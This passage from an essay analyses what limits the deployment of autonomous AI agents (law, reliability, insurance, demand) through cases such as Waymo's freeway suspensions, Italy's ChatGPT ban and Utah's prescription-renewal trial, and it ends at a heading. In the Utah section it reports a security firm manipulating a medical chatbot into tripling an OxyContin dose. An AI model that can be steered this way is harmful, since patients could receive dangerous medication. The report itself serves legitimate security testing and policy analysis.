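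The Miami Herald also reports that Elon Musk told investors Tesla would pause the programme until version 15 of its driving software was ready. Tesla set this limit itself. On 3 September 2026 it sent dozens of Cybercabs without steering wheels or pedals onto Austin's streets, though it still trails Waymo in cars and trips.

### X-rays, debt claims and web browsing

The same method works outside driving, though the comparisons are rougher because the products differ more from place to place.

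In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist and passes the rest to a person. At the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared many tools that help radiologists read images, but none that reports chest X-rays by itself. Because chest X-rays look much the same in Europe and the United States, this gap of more than three years suggests that law limits deployment in the United States. But approval only allows a company to sell the software. Hospitals still have to decide whether to trust it, and American insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation, so approval alone might not bring it into use. This legal difference also affects only the healthy X-rays that the software can recognise with confidence.

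In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-based firm that helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. US states restrict legal practice to licensed lawyers, and in 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have an AI advise a defendant in traffic court after warnings that this could be a crime. Law explains part of this difference, but reliability matters in both cases. The English regulator allowed Garfield to operate under conditions that address unreliability. Garfield needs the client's approval for each step, may not suggest case law because it might invent cases, and has named solicitors who are accountable for its work. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one.

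OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to American subscribers on 23 January 2025. Subscribers in the UK, Japan, India and several other countries got it four weeks later, but the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland had to wait longer. Some delay is normal when a company releases a product in stages, so only the wait beyond those four weeks could be due to European law. Data protection rules alone are an unlikely explanation, since the UK's are close to the EU's. Switzerland had to wait even though it isn't in the EU and doesn't apply the EU's AI Act, so OpenAI may have grouped countries by region instead of checking each one's law.

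How long a rule delays deployment matters as much as whether it does. A rule that delays an agent by a few weeks hardly affects how widely the agent is used after five years, but a three-year delay may span several generations of models.

### What spoils the comparison

Places with different laws usually differ in other ways. Waymo's ten cities have mild winters, while New York has snow, dense traffic and crowds of pedestrians, so Waymo's absence from New York doesn't prove that its cars could work there all year. Weather probably isn't the whole explanation, because Waymo could suspend service on snowy days, but the law keeps it out every day. New York is also the most valuable market in the country, so Waymo would probably have come early if the law had allowed it.

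Companies also choose where to start. *The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, describes how new firms pick places with favourable rules and then press other places to change theirs, while states compete for the business. This selection makes strict laws look more harmful than they are. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and puts 500 in each of two lenient cities. If a third city lifts its ban, the company may send 300 cars there, but until it can build more, it has to take them from the other two. The ban limited deployment in the third city without reducing the total. Aurora is in roughly this position because its fleet depends on how fast a supplier can fit out trucks. A software company doesn't face the same limit because it can copy its agent at little cost.

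Technological readiness can also lead to legalisation. Governors tend to propose legalising robotaxis once a company is ready to run them, so legalisation and service would come at about the same time even if the old law had never stopped anyone. Arizona and Texas are useful cases because they acted years before the technology was ready.

The opposite error can arise when a company designs one product for its strictest market. Suppose Spanish law requires that customers be able to reach a person within three minutes, so the online shop adds a button for this to its refund agent. The shop offers the button everywhere because one version is cheaper to maintain. The share of refunds that a clerk handles might then be the same in Spain and Portugal, and a researcher would conclude that the Spanish rule makes no difference, even though it changed the service in both countries.

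The best comparisons use the same version of an agent, on the same date, in places with similar customers and conditions, where the laws differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Some of this is easier with software agents, because snow doesn't affect them and a shop can offer the same agent in two countries on the same day. The shop should still ask its developers which features they built to satisfy a law somewhere else.

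## Measuring what changes when a rule changes

Places with different laws also differ in weather, customers and much else. When one place changes a rule, a researcher can compare the use of agents there before and after the change, which removes most of these lasting differences. But agents improve every few months, so their use may rise after a repeal even if the rule never limited it.

### Subtracting the trend

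Suppose that two countries both require a clerk to approve refunds above €50, and that agents handle 10% of all refunds unchecked in each. The first country repeals the rule. A year later, agents handle 40% of refunds there and 30% in the second country, where better models have taken over more of the small refunds. A before-and-after comparison would credit the repeal with the full 30 points. But use rose by 20 points in the country that kept the rule, so the rule accounts for only 10 of the 30:

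$$(40-10)-(30-10)=10$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It takes the change in an outcome in a place where a rule changed and subtracts the change over the same period in a place where the rule stayed the same.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that use in the first country would also have risen by 20 points without the repeal. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether use rose by similar amounts in both countries before the repeal. If the share went from 4% to 7% to 10% in both, the assumption is plausible. If it went from 2% to 5% to 10% in the first country and from 8% to 9% to 10% in the second, the first was already growing faster, and the estimated effect of the repeal would include some of that growth.

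The estimate also depends on whether "the same trend" means the same rise in percentage points or the same rate of growth. Suppose the second country had instead started at 5% and reached 15%. If use in the first country would also have risen by 10 points without the repeal, the repeal added 20 points. If it would also have tripled, to 30%, the repeal added only 10 points. Differences this large are likely early in a technology's spread, when use multiplies from a low base. Choosing a comparison country with a similar starting level avoids most of the problem.

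### What each limit predicts

The timing of the response helps show which limit was binding. In this invented example, a new and more reliable model comes out in both countries at the start of the third quarter after the repeal. The figures are the extra percentage points of refunds that agents handle unchecked in the country that repealed the rule.

| What held the agents back | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
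|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Something other than the law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The law and reliability together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Use jumps soon after the repeal if only the law was binding, and grows just as it does elsewhere if the law was not binding. The delayed rise in the last row comes from refunds that were blocked by both the rule and the limits of the current model, like the 50 in the shop's first example. The agent can handle these only once the better model arrives, and only where the rule has been repealed. Researchers who stopped measuring after six months would conclude that the repeal had no effect.

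Companies also need time to build and test a service, which can delay the rise even if the agent was good enough all along. If that is the cause, each company should launch after the repeal by roughly the time it takes to build and test its service. If reliability is the cause, launches should cluster after the new model's release, and companies still using the old model shouldn't launch.

Tightening a rule reduces the use of agents if people were using them for what the rule now forbids, and otherwise leaves use unchanged.

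### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more such incidents followed on 19 April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo's own safety committee then suspended freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the problem.

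Seven more incidents occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide on 19 May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026), almost its entire US fleet. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two causes: the software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

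The corrections were not enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

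On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin that day, although the DMV has no authority outside California. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept carrying passengers on city streets. Freeway rides were still suspended on 20 November, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) was published.

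| 2026 | Incidents on freeways | Order from a regulator | Where Waymo stopped freeway rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Six in Phoenix | None reported | Phoenix |
| May | Seven in the Bay Area | Unclear | All markets |
| November | Three cars in a closure and one at a traffic break, in the Bay Area | Ban in California | All markets |

The entry for May is unclear because the accounts differ. A DMV spokesman told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed the 18 May incidents, but did not say who imposed the restrictions. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted its freeway operations voluntarily and notified regulators itself.

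Commercial freeway rides fell to zero both in California and in the three states without a ban, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate of the ban's effect would be zero. That estimate is correct if Waymo would have stopped everywhere anyway, but badly wrong if the California order caused the withdrawal in all four states. The method assumes that a rule in one place has no effect in the others, which is often false for a company with a single fleet running the same software.

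### Why Waymo stopped everywhere

There is good evidence that unreliability was at least part of the reason. The fault appeared in two states, and Waymo recalled almost its whole fleet, which suggests it did not consider the problem local. In April it stopped in Phoenix, though no regulator is reported to have asked it to. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it restricted its other markets in November to "evaluate our performance". Keeping specialists in the cars during freeway tests also makes sense if the cars still need checking.

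The dates suggest that the ban was probably also binding in California for a time, though perhaps only for the few days that Waymo would otherwise have taken to decide to stop. In May Waymo withdrew one day after the incidents that the DMV cites. In November it kept selling freeway rides for five days after the car tried to pass the highway patrol, and stopped only on the day of the ban. Waymo may have spent those days investigating, or it may have thought that four cars were too few to justify stopping, since it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

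Fear of other regulators would explain why Waymo acted in four states at once. Texas can revoke a company's authorisation under its new permit law, and two federal agencies were already investigating Waymo's software after one of its cars struck a child near a school in January. Fear of liability would also explain it. If a Waymo had hit a road worker in Phoenix on 12 November, a jury would have heard that California had declared the same kind of driving an "imminent hazard" a day earlier. The order therefore made the likely consequences of a failure worse for Waymo, which raised the reliability it needed even in states where the order had no legal force.

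Waymo may also have wanted to protect its reputation. Potter quotes the company as saying it takes public feedback seriously, and the video had spread widely by then. But the DMV's order and Waymo's wider suspension only became news on 17 November, six days after both took effect. A company that mainly wanted to reassure the public would probably have announced its decision at once. The delay is only weak evidence against this motive, because Waymo could have expected the order to become public and wanted to have stopped before it did.

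The most likely account is that the fault gave Waymo a reason to stop, while the order decided the date and made continuing elsewhere look reckless. What Waymo does next will be more informative than its statements:

- If it resumes in Phoenix while the ban stands, it considers the cars reliable enough, and the law is what keeps them off California's freeways.
- If it resumes everywhere only once California relents, the California order works as a national rule.
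- If California lifts the ban and Waymo still stays off the freeways, its own standard of reliability is the limit.

A similar withdrawal could easily happen with software agents. If a Spanish regulator found that a shop's refund agent was cheating customers, the shop could suspend it in Portugal too within minutes, and probably would, because the same model would be making the same mistakes there.

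### Rules that respond to failures

California's order is a legal constraint, but an unusual one, because the DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. In New York, a flawless car would still have to wait for legislators. A rule like California's in effect adds a second reliability threshold. If the company's own threshold is $r_c$ and the regulator's is $r_g$, an agent with success rate *p* runs unchecked only when

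$$p \ge \max(r_c, r_g)$$

A regulator's reliability threshold limits deployment only if the agent is good enough for the company but not for the regulator. Suppose a company would deploy an agent that is 99% reliable, but the regulator requires 99.9%. If the agent is 99.5% reliable, the company would deploy it once the rule was repealed. Repeal would change nothing for an agent that is 98% reliable, because it also falls short of the company's own threshold.

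Before-and-after comparisons of rules like these are also distorted because regulators act when things have gone badly. Suppose robotaxis in each of 20 cities average five incidents a month, with some variation by chance. One month a city has ten, and its regulator imposes new restrictions. The next month's count will probably be closer to five whatever the regulator does, so the restrictions will appear to have roughly halved incidents. The company may also cut back service on its own after a month with ten incidents, and a researcher comparing robotaxi use before and after the rule would attribute the whole decline to the rule.

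A better comparison is with a place that had the same kind of failure but no order. For California in November, that place is Phoenix in April, where Waymo also stopped. This suggests the ban affected when Waymo stopped, and possibly for how long, more than whether it stopped. The May withdrawal lasted about ten weeks. If Phoenix reopens after a similar time and California stays closed for another six months, those six months are a reasonable estimate of how much the order lengthened the stoppage.

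### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is an early example of a sudden restriction with a comparison group. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because of a recent leak, doubts about the legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April after making changes. The authority had given no public warning, so programmers had no time to prepare.

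In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study how much programmers depended on the chatbot. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% relative to the others' in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant increase in the use of tools to bypass the ban.

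On this evidence, the ban constrained programmers for about two days. It stayed in force after that, but many people had apparently found a way around it. A researcher who compared monthly totals might have found almost no effect and concluded that programmers did not need ChatGPT, even though they may have needed it enough to evade the ban. But the recovery may instead have come from programmers going back to their old methods or switching to GitHub's own coding assistant, which the order did not affect.

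The 50% figure is also fragile. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same two economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. This does not fit a general collapse in output. The 50% figure also covers only two business days, and anything else that affected output in Italy that week would look like an effect of the ban.

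The study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about agents. In 2023, programmers read ChatGPT's snippets and pasted them in themselves, so the ban removed a supervised tool rather than an autonomous agent. Companies would probably find it harder to evade a ban than programmers, who can hide their connections. A bank that ran a forbidden agent, for example, would leave records for its auditors.

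### Utah's prescription trial

Utah law normally requires a licensed clinician to issue a prescription. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use its AI system to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. It did this under a programme that relaxes rules for selected AI companies while the state monitors them.

The permission covers only renewals of about 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, and it excludes strong painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients pay $4 per renewal. The system must pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class.

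This design loosens the law in steps and collects evidence about reliability at each one. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that class is below about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough depends on the medicine. If a doctor's review cost $20 and a bad renewal did $2,000 of harm on average, the required reliability would be 99%, and 250 clean renewals would nearly establish it. If a bad renewal of another medicine did $20,000 of harm, the required reliability would be 99.9%, and the state would need about 3,000 clean renewals.

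Doctronic's results before the trial are encouraging but indirect. It told the state that its treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. Urgent care is a different task from renewals, where the main dangers are a missed interaction or a condition that has changed, and a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong. Deliberate manipulation is another risk. In early 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the painkiller OxyContin. The trial excludes that drug, so the attack would not have worked there directly, but reviewing 250 honest patients would not reveal this kind of failure.

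Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system as a doctor's policy covers a doctor. The insurance replaces a liability the company can't estimate with a premium it can budget for, though it doesn't make errors less harmful. The company therefore removed much of its uncertainty about liability at the same time as Utah relaxed a legal constraint. If renewals grow quickly, Utah's results alone won't show how much of that growth another state would get if it relaxed the rule but the company had no insurance.

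The most useful number will be how many renewals the system completes alone after the first 250 in each class. A rapid rise would suggest that the law had been the main limit. If few patients use the system despite the $4 price, demand or trust is the more likely obstacle. If the system refers most cases to a doctor, the limit is capability or reliability.

### Eye screening after 2018

Diabetic eye screening has had much longer to adjust to a rule change. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first medical AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year.

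Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of those without. Both rates exceeded the targets set before the trial. The company that makes the software carries malpractice insurance for its results.

If the law had been the only limit, use should have jumped in 2018. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched about 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found 15,097 for autonomous eye screening, all under a billing code that only came into use in 2021. About 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, and guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination for most of them, or roughly 70 million examinations in the nearly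 two and a half years between the code's introduction and mid-2023. Even if the database missed nine out of ten claims, the software would have done only about 0.2% of those examinations.

The authorisation was necessary but clearly not sufficient for widespread use. The software had met its targets, so capability and reliability are unlikely to be the main reasons for low use. For the first three years, clinics had no specific billing code for the test, so payment was an obvious obstacle. Use did not surge after the code was introduced either. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and connect the results to its records, so price and integration are the most likely remaining limits.

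Evidence from clinics that installed the software supports this. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either autonomous screening at their clinic or referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the share of patients who got their yearly test rose by 7.6 percentage points more between 2019 and 2021 at clinics that adopted the software than at clinics that did not. Patients evidently accepted the test when clinics offered it, so low patient demand does not explain the low national figure.

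The federal authorisation is hard to study with difference-in-differences because it applied to every state on the same day, which leaves no American comparison group. The Johns Hopkins study avoids this problem by comparing clinics, but it measures the software's effect on patients rather than the authorisation's effect on adoption.

A refund agent would probably spread faster than eye screening once it was legal, because it needs no camera and no new billing code from insurers. Agents in medicine, and perhaps in law and public administration, are more like eye screening, so their use may barely grow for years after a repeal.

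### Laws that cover a whole industry

Direct estimates of how AI laws affect adoption are still scarce because most of the laws are recent and the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The closest large study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024), concerns the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. It compared European companies with similar American ones that used the same cloud services. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison predicted. Agents depend on both, so a broad law can evidently slow a technology without prohibiting it. However, the study doesn't show how much of the lost computing would have been useful.

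Anyone who repeats this for an AI law will have to deal with anticipation, because legislators usually announce a law long before it applies and companies respond early. In the refund example, suppose shops in the first country expect the repeal and start using agents a few months ahead, so the share is already 15% on the day of the repeal. A researcher who measures from that day finds a rise of 25 points, subtracts 20 and puts the effect at 5 points instead of 10. If shops instead delay planned launches until the repeal, the starting level is lower and the researcher overestimates the effect. Measuring from before the announcement avoids both errors.

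The enforcement of a rule can also differ from its text. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the missing audits do not prove that anyone broke it. But if the use of hiring tools did not decline after July 2023, that would not show that audits are cheap, since few employers seem to have published one. Researchers need to know when companies began to obey a rule, if they did, because that may be later than the date in the statute.

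Several changes often happen at once. A state that legalises an agent may also fund trials of it, and a new model may come out the same month. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of the new model if companies in both that state and the comparison state can use it, but it cannot separate the legal change from the funding. Studying a group affected by only one of them can help. If the state legalised the agent only for small shops but offered funding to all, difference-in-differences for large shops would measure the effect of the funding alone.

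Finally, most changes in AI law affect only one or two places, and having thousands of users in each does not make up for that. A common check is to pretend that each of the other places had changed its rule and calculate the effect for each. If Utah alone among 50 states relaxed a rule and its rise was the largest of all 50, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 50, or 2%. If six other states had equally large rises without changing their rules, the probability would be 7 in 50, or 14%. Waymo sold freeway rides in only four states, so even if the rides had stopped only in California, this check could not have given a probability below 1 in 4, or 25%.

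## Estimating what would happen if a rule were lifted

Governments have never lifted most of the rules that keep agents under supervision, so there is no before and after to compare. A researcher can still estimate what a repeal would do, in five steps:

1. Name the exact rule, including which tasks it covers and what it demands.
2. List who would run an agent unchecked without it, and how soon.
3. Compare the agent's success rate with the rate it needs to run unchecked.
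4. Look for the next constraint, which could stop the agent once the rule has gone.
5. State a forecast with a number and a date, so that events can prove it wrong.

### A bank that must approve every refund

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 refund requests a day. An agent prepares each refund, and the law requires an employee to approve it before the bank pays. A review costs $3 and a wrong refund costs $60. If reviewers catch every error, the bank would break even by dropping the reviews when the agent's success rate is 1 − 3/60, or 95%. The bank already knows the agent's success rate because its reviewers record every correction.

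| Requests | Number a day | Success rate | Average loss per unchecked request | Daily saving from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 99% | $0.60 | $1,200 |
| Harder | 300 | 94% | $3.60 | −$180 |
| Unusual | 200 | 70% | $18.00 | −$3,000 |

Lifting the rule would end reviews only for the routine requests. The bank would save $1,500 a day on reviews and lose $300 a day to five wrong refunds, for a net gain of $1,200 a day. It would choose to keep reviewing the other 500 requests.

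The agent falls just short on the harder requests. Suppose a new model raises its success rate on them from 94% to 97%. While the rule is in force, this saves nothing, because the bank has to pay for the 300 reviews anyway and the reviewers already catch the errors. If the rule were lifted, the same improvement would save $360 a day. A researcher who saw the bank turn down the better model today might conclude that the bank doesn't care about reliability, when the rule is what keeps the improvement from saving money.

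Capability limits the agent's use on the unusual requests. The agent fails the same 60 of them in the same way each time, so rerunning it would not help. If the bank could recognise those 60 in advance, it could leave the other 140 to the agent after the rule was repealed and save another $420 a day.

The estimate for the routine requests is much more certain than the one for the harder requests, where a small error in the inputs changes the answer. The agent is good enough for the routine requests unless a wrong refund costs more than $300. If a wrong refund costs $45, or if reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the agent is already good enough for the harder requests too, and a repeal would free 800 requests instead of 500.

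An estimate for a whole country must also account for how ready each bank is. Suppose there are ten banks like this one, but only four have an agent preparing refunds. Those four could drop the routine reviews within weeks and save $4,800 a day in total. The other six would first have to buy an agent and connect it to their systems, so it might take a year or more for the savings to reach the full $12,000 a day.

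A researcher might forecast that, six months after the repeal, the first bank will pay between 450 and 550 of every 1,000 refunds without review. If the figure turns out to be near 800, the researcher probably overestimated the cost of an error or the skill of the reviewers. If it stays near zero, the researcher missed another constraint.

### Four tests from development economics

Outsiders rarely have records this good, so they have to infer the constraint from how people behave. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out strategies for doing this with whole economies. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four tests from that work to find out whether a shortage of skills is holding a country back. If something scarce is the binding constraint, its price should be high, activity should rise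 when more of it becomes available, people should be trying to get round the shortage, and those who need it least should do best. The last test is known as "camels and hippos", because a desert with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water.

Taxi medallions give a legal limit an unusually clear price. New York caps the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to have a medallion, and in 2014 medallions sold for more than $1 million. Prices then collapsed as Uber and Lyft sold rides without medallions, although the cap remained. A low permit price can therefore mean either that the rule never mattered or that people have found a way around it.

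Santos and Hani compare Ghana with Thailand to examine whether economic activity responds to more schooling. Ghana expanded schooling faster, but its income per person stagnated, so a lack of schooling was probably not its main problem. Thailand's economy took off as schooling improved, but they warn that Japanese companies were investing heavily there at the same time.

Before a rule is repealed, a researcher can look for smaller changes, such as an exemption, a trial permit or a temporary shortage of reviewers. If the bank's refunds back up whenever reviewers are on holiday, the reviews are slowing refunds down. But the same backlog would form whether the bank reviewed refunds because the law required it or because the agent made mistakes, so the researcher also needs to know how many refunds the reviewers correct.

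### What insurance prices measure

Insurance can cover an agent's mistakes but can't make a banned deployment legal, so premiums are evidence about reliability and liability more than about legal constraints. Reviewing the bank's 500 routine refunds costs $547,500 a year, while the wrong refunds among them would cost about $109,500. If the law allowed it, the bank would save money by replacing the reviews with insurance against all the errors, at any premium below $547,500. The part of the premium above $109,500 would cover the insurer's overheads, its profit and its doubts about the agent.

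Real premiums are hard to interpret in this way because they cover very different companies and risks. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that standalone AI liability policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with maximum payouts of $2 million to $50 million. Comparing what one company pays with and without human review would be more useful.

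Often there is no price because insurers refuse cover. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. It argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Santos and Hani describe a similar difficulty with credit, where the interest rate doesn't show how scarce loans are if banks are rationing them. Surveys can partly make up for the missing price. In one that CSIS cites, of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI.

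So far, though, exclusions have probably not stopped many agents. AIG got permission to exclude AI but told regulators it had no plans to do so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, but an expert who helped write them did not know how many insurers were adopting them. These exclusions concern injuries, property damage and advertising harms, so they would not apply to a wrong refund. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports broader exclusions for claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems", which probably would apply to a wrong refund. But cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue,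 Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

It is also unclear whether insurers are cautious because agents fail too often or because nobody knows how often they fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents' capabilities appear to be outpacing their reliability, which makes incidents more severe. But the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS mainly attributes insurers' caution to a lack of loss data and to their inability to see how customers use AI. If ignorance is the main problem, premiums for an unchanged agent should fall as insurers collect more data, whereas if unreliability is the problem, premiums should fall only for better agents.

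A new insurance policy may soon provide more data. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell US businesses a policy for agents that handle payments and customer service, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval.

Insurers could also become the next constraint after a repeal. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, note that underwriters have begun to ask companies about their procedures for keeping a human in the loop. If the bank's insurer required an employee to approve every refund, the bank would still need those approvals after the law was repealed.

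### Ways round a limit

A workaround suggests that something limits deployment, but the same workaround can have different causes. When a driverless taxi meets a situation it can't interpret, it can ask a remote worker for advice. Remote workers can therefore compensate for limited reliability, letting a company operate without drivers before its cars can handle every situation. In Germany, however, the law requires a remote supervisor. If a company there employs only as many as the law requires, it may employ them because of the law. If it employs more, or also employs them in places where the law doesn't require them, its cars probably need the help, and repealing the requirement would not eliminate many of these jobs.

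People sometimes comply with a sign-off rule in name only. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system that flagged claims automatically. Cigna disputed the report. Signing off that quickly suggests that the reviewer sees little point in the review and that lifting the rule would change little. If the bank's employees approved each routine refund in two seconds, at a wage of $36 an hour, each review would cost 2 cents instead of $3 and would catch almost nothing. Lifting the rule would then save the bank about $10 a day on routine refunds instead of $1,200.

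Employees also use AI tools that their employer has not approved. Insurers now ask companies how they detect this "shadow AI", according to *When AI goes off-script* by another law firm, Browne Jacobson. Such use suggests that an employer's ban is holding back tools that staff find capable enough to be worth the risk. It is poor evidence that the tools are reliable enough for the employer, because the employee doesn't bear the full cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong refund costs the bank $60 but costs the employee only a reprimand, which she would pay $5 to avoid. If she values the effort of checking the agent's work at $3, she will stop checking once the agent is right more than 40% of the time, while the bank would want her to keep checking until it is right more than 95% of the time.

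### Why coding agents succeeded first

Software engineering accounts for a large share of agent use. On the camels-and-hippos test, this could mean that the law is holding agents back in other fields, because few laws restrict programming. But mistakes in code are also easier to catch and undo, so coding agents don't need to be as reliable. We can't tell from their success which advantage matters more.

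Santos and Hani's example of South Africa has the same weakness. The country's exports lean towards industries that use a lot of machinery and few skilled workers, which suggests that skills are scarce. But apartheid governments also subsidised capital, which would favour the same industries.

A better test separates the two advantages:

| | Mistakes are easy to catch and undo | Mistakes are costly |
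|---|---|---|
| **The law rarely requires a person** | Editing code in a sandbox | Changing live software |
| **The law often requires a person** | Drafting a claim for a small debt | Prescribing medicine |

Agents should run unchecked across the top row if law is the main limit, and down the left column, except where the law stops them, if reliability is. Changes to live software help distinguish the two explanations because the law seldom prevents agents from making them without review. Only about a third of the companies with autonomous agents in VentureBeat's August survey already allowed some of these changes without review, which is weak evidence that reliability, or proof of it, is the main limit. Small debt claims would test the legal explanation, but one authorised firm in England is too little evidence for a conclusion.

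### If New York allowed driverless taxis tomorrow

If New York State and New York City both legalised driverless taxis in December 2026, Waymo would probably be the first to operate them, and its record in other cities looks good enough. According to Nessen, the corrected Hunter College study also found that Waymo had 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than New York's for-hire vehicles.

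The delays of more than two years in Arizona and five in Texas are a poor guide to timing because the technology was still immature. The delay in Los Angeles is too short to be a good guide. The public got its first rides two weeks after California approved Waymo's paid service there on 1 March 2024, but Waymo had been preparing for well over a year. A fairer comparison is the time between Waymo announcing a city and carrying its first public passengers there without a driver.

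| City | Waymo announced it | First public rides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 months |
| Miami | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 months |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | March 2024 | 17 months |
| Austin | August 2023 | March 2025 | 19 months |

The median delay is 15 months, which would put a New York opening in March 2028. Waymo might be faster because it has already tested in the city and has more experience than it had in 2023, but it might be slower because it would probably want to test through at least one New York winter. The table also leaves out cities that Waymo has announced but hasn't opened yet, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

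A reasonable forecast is an even chance that public driverless rides would start by March 2028 and a 90% chance that they would start by the end of 2029. If both governments kept their permission in place and Waymo still had no service by 2030, something besides the law was probably also keeping it out. A launch within six months would mean that preparation in other cities was a bad guide to the timing.

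The next constraint would probably be the number of cars. New York has restricted new for-hire licences since 2018, and legalising robotaxis might not exempt them. A bill in Washington, D.C., would cap their number and tax operators 15 cents per mile, according to Axios. Waymo's fleet of about 3,900 cars was giving 500,000 rides a week in mid-2026, or roughly 130 per car. At that rate, 300 cars in New York would provide nearly 40,000 rides a week, less than 1% of the city's taxi and ride-hailing trips. Driverless taxis could therefore operate legally there for years before they carried many passengers.

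### When the signs conflict

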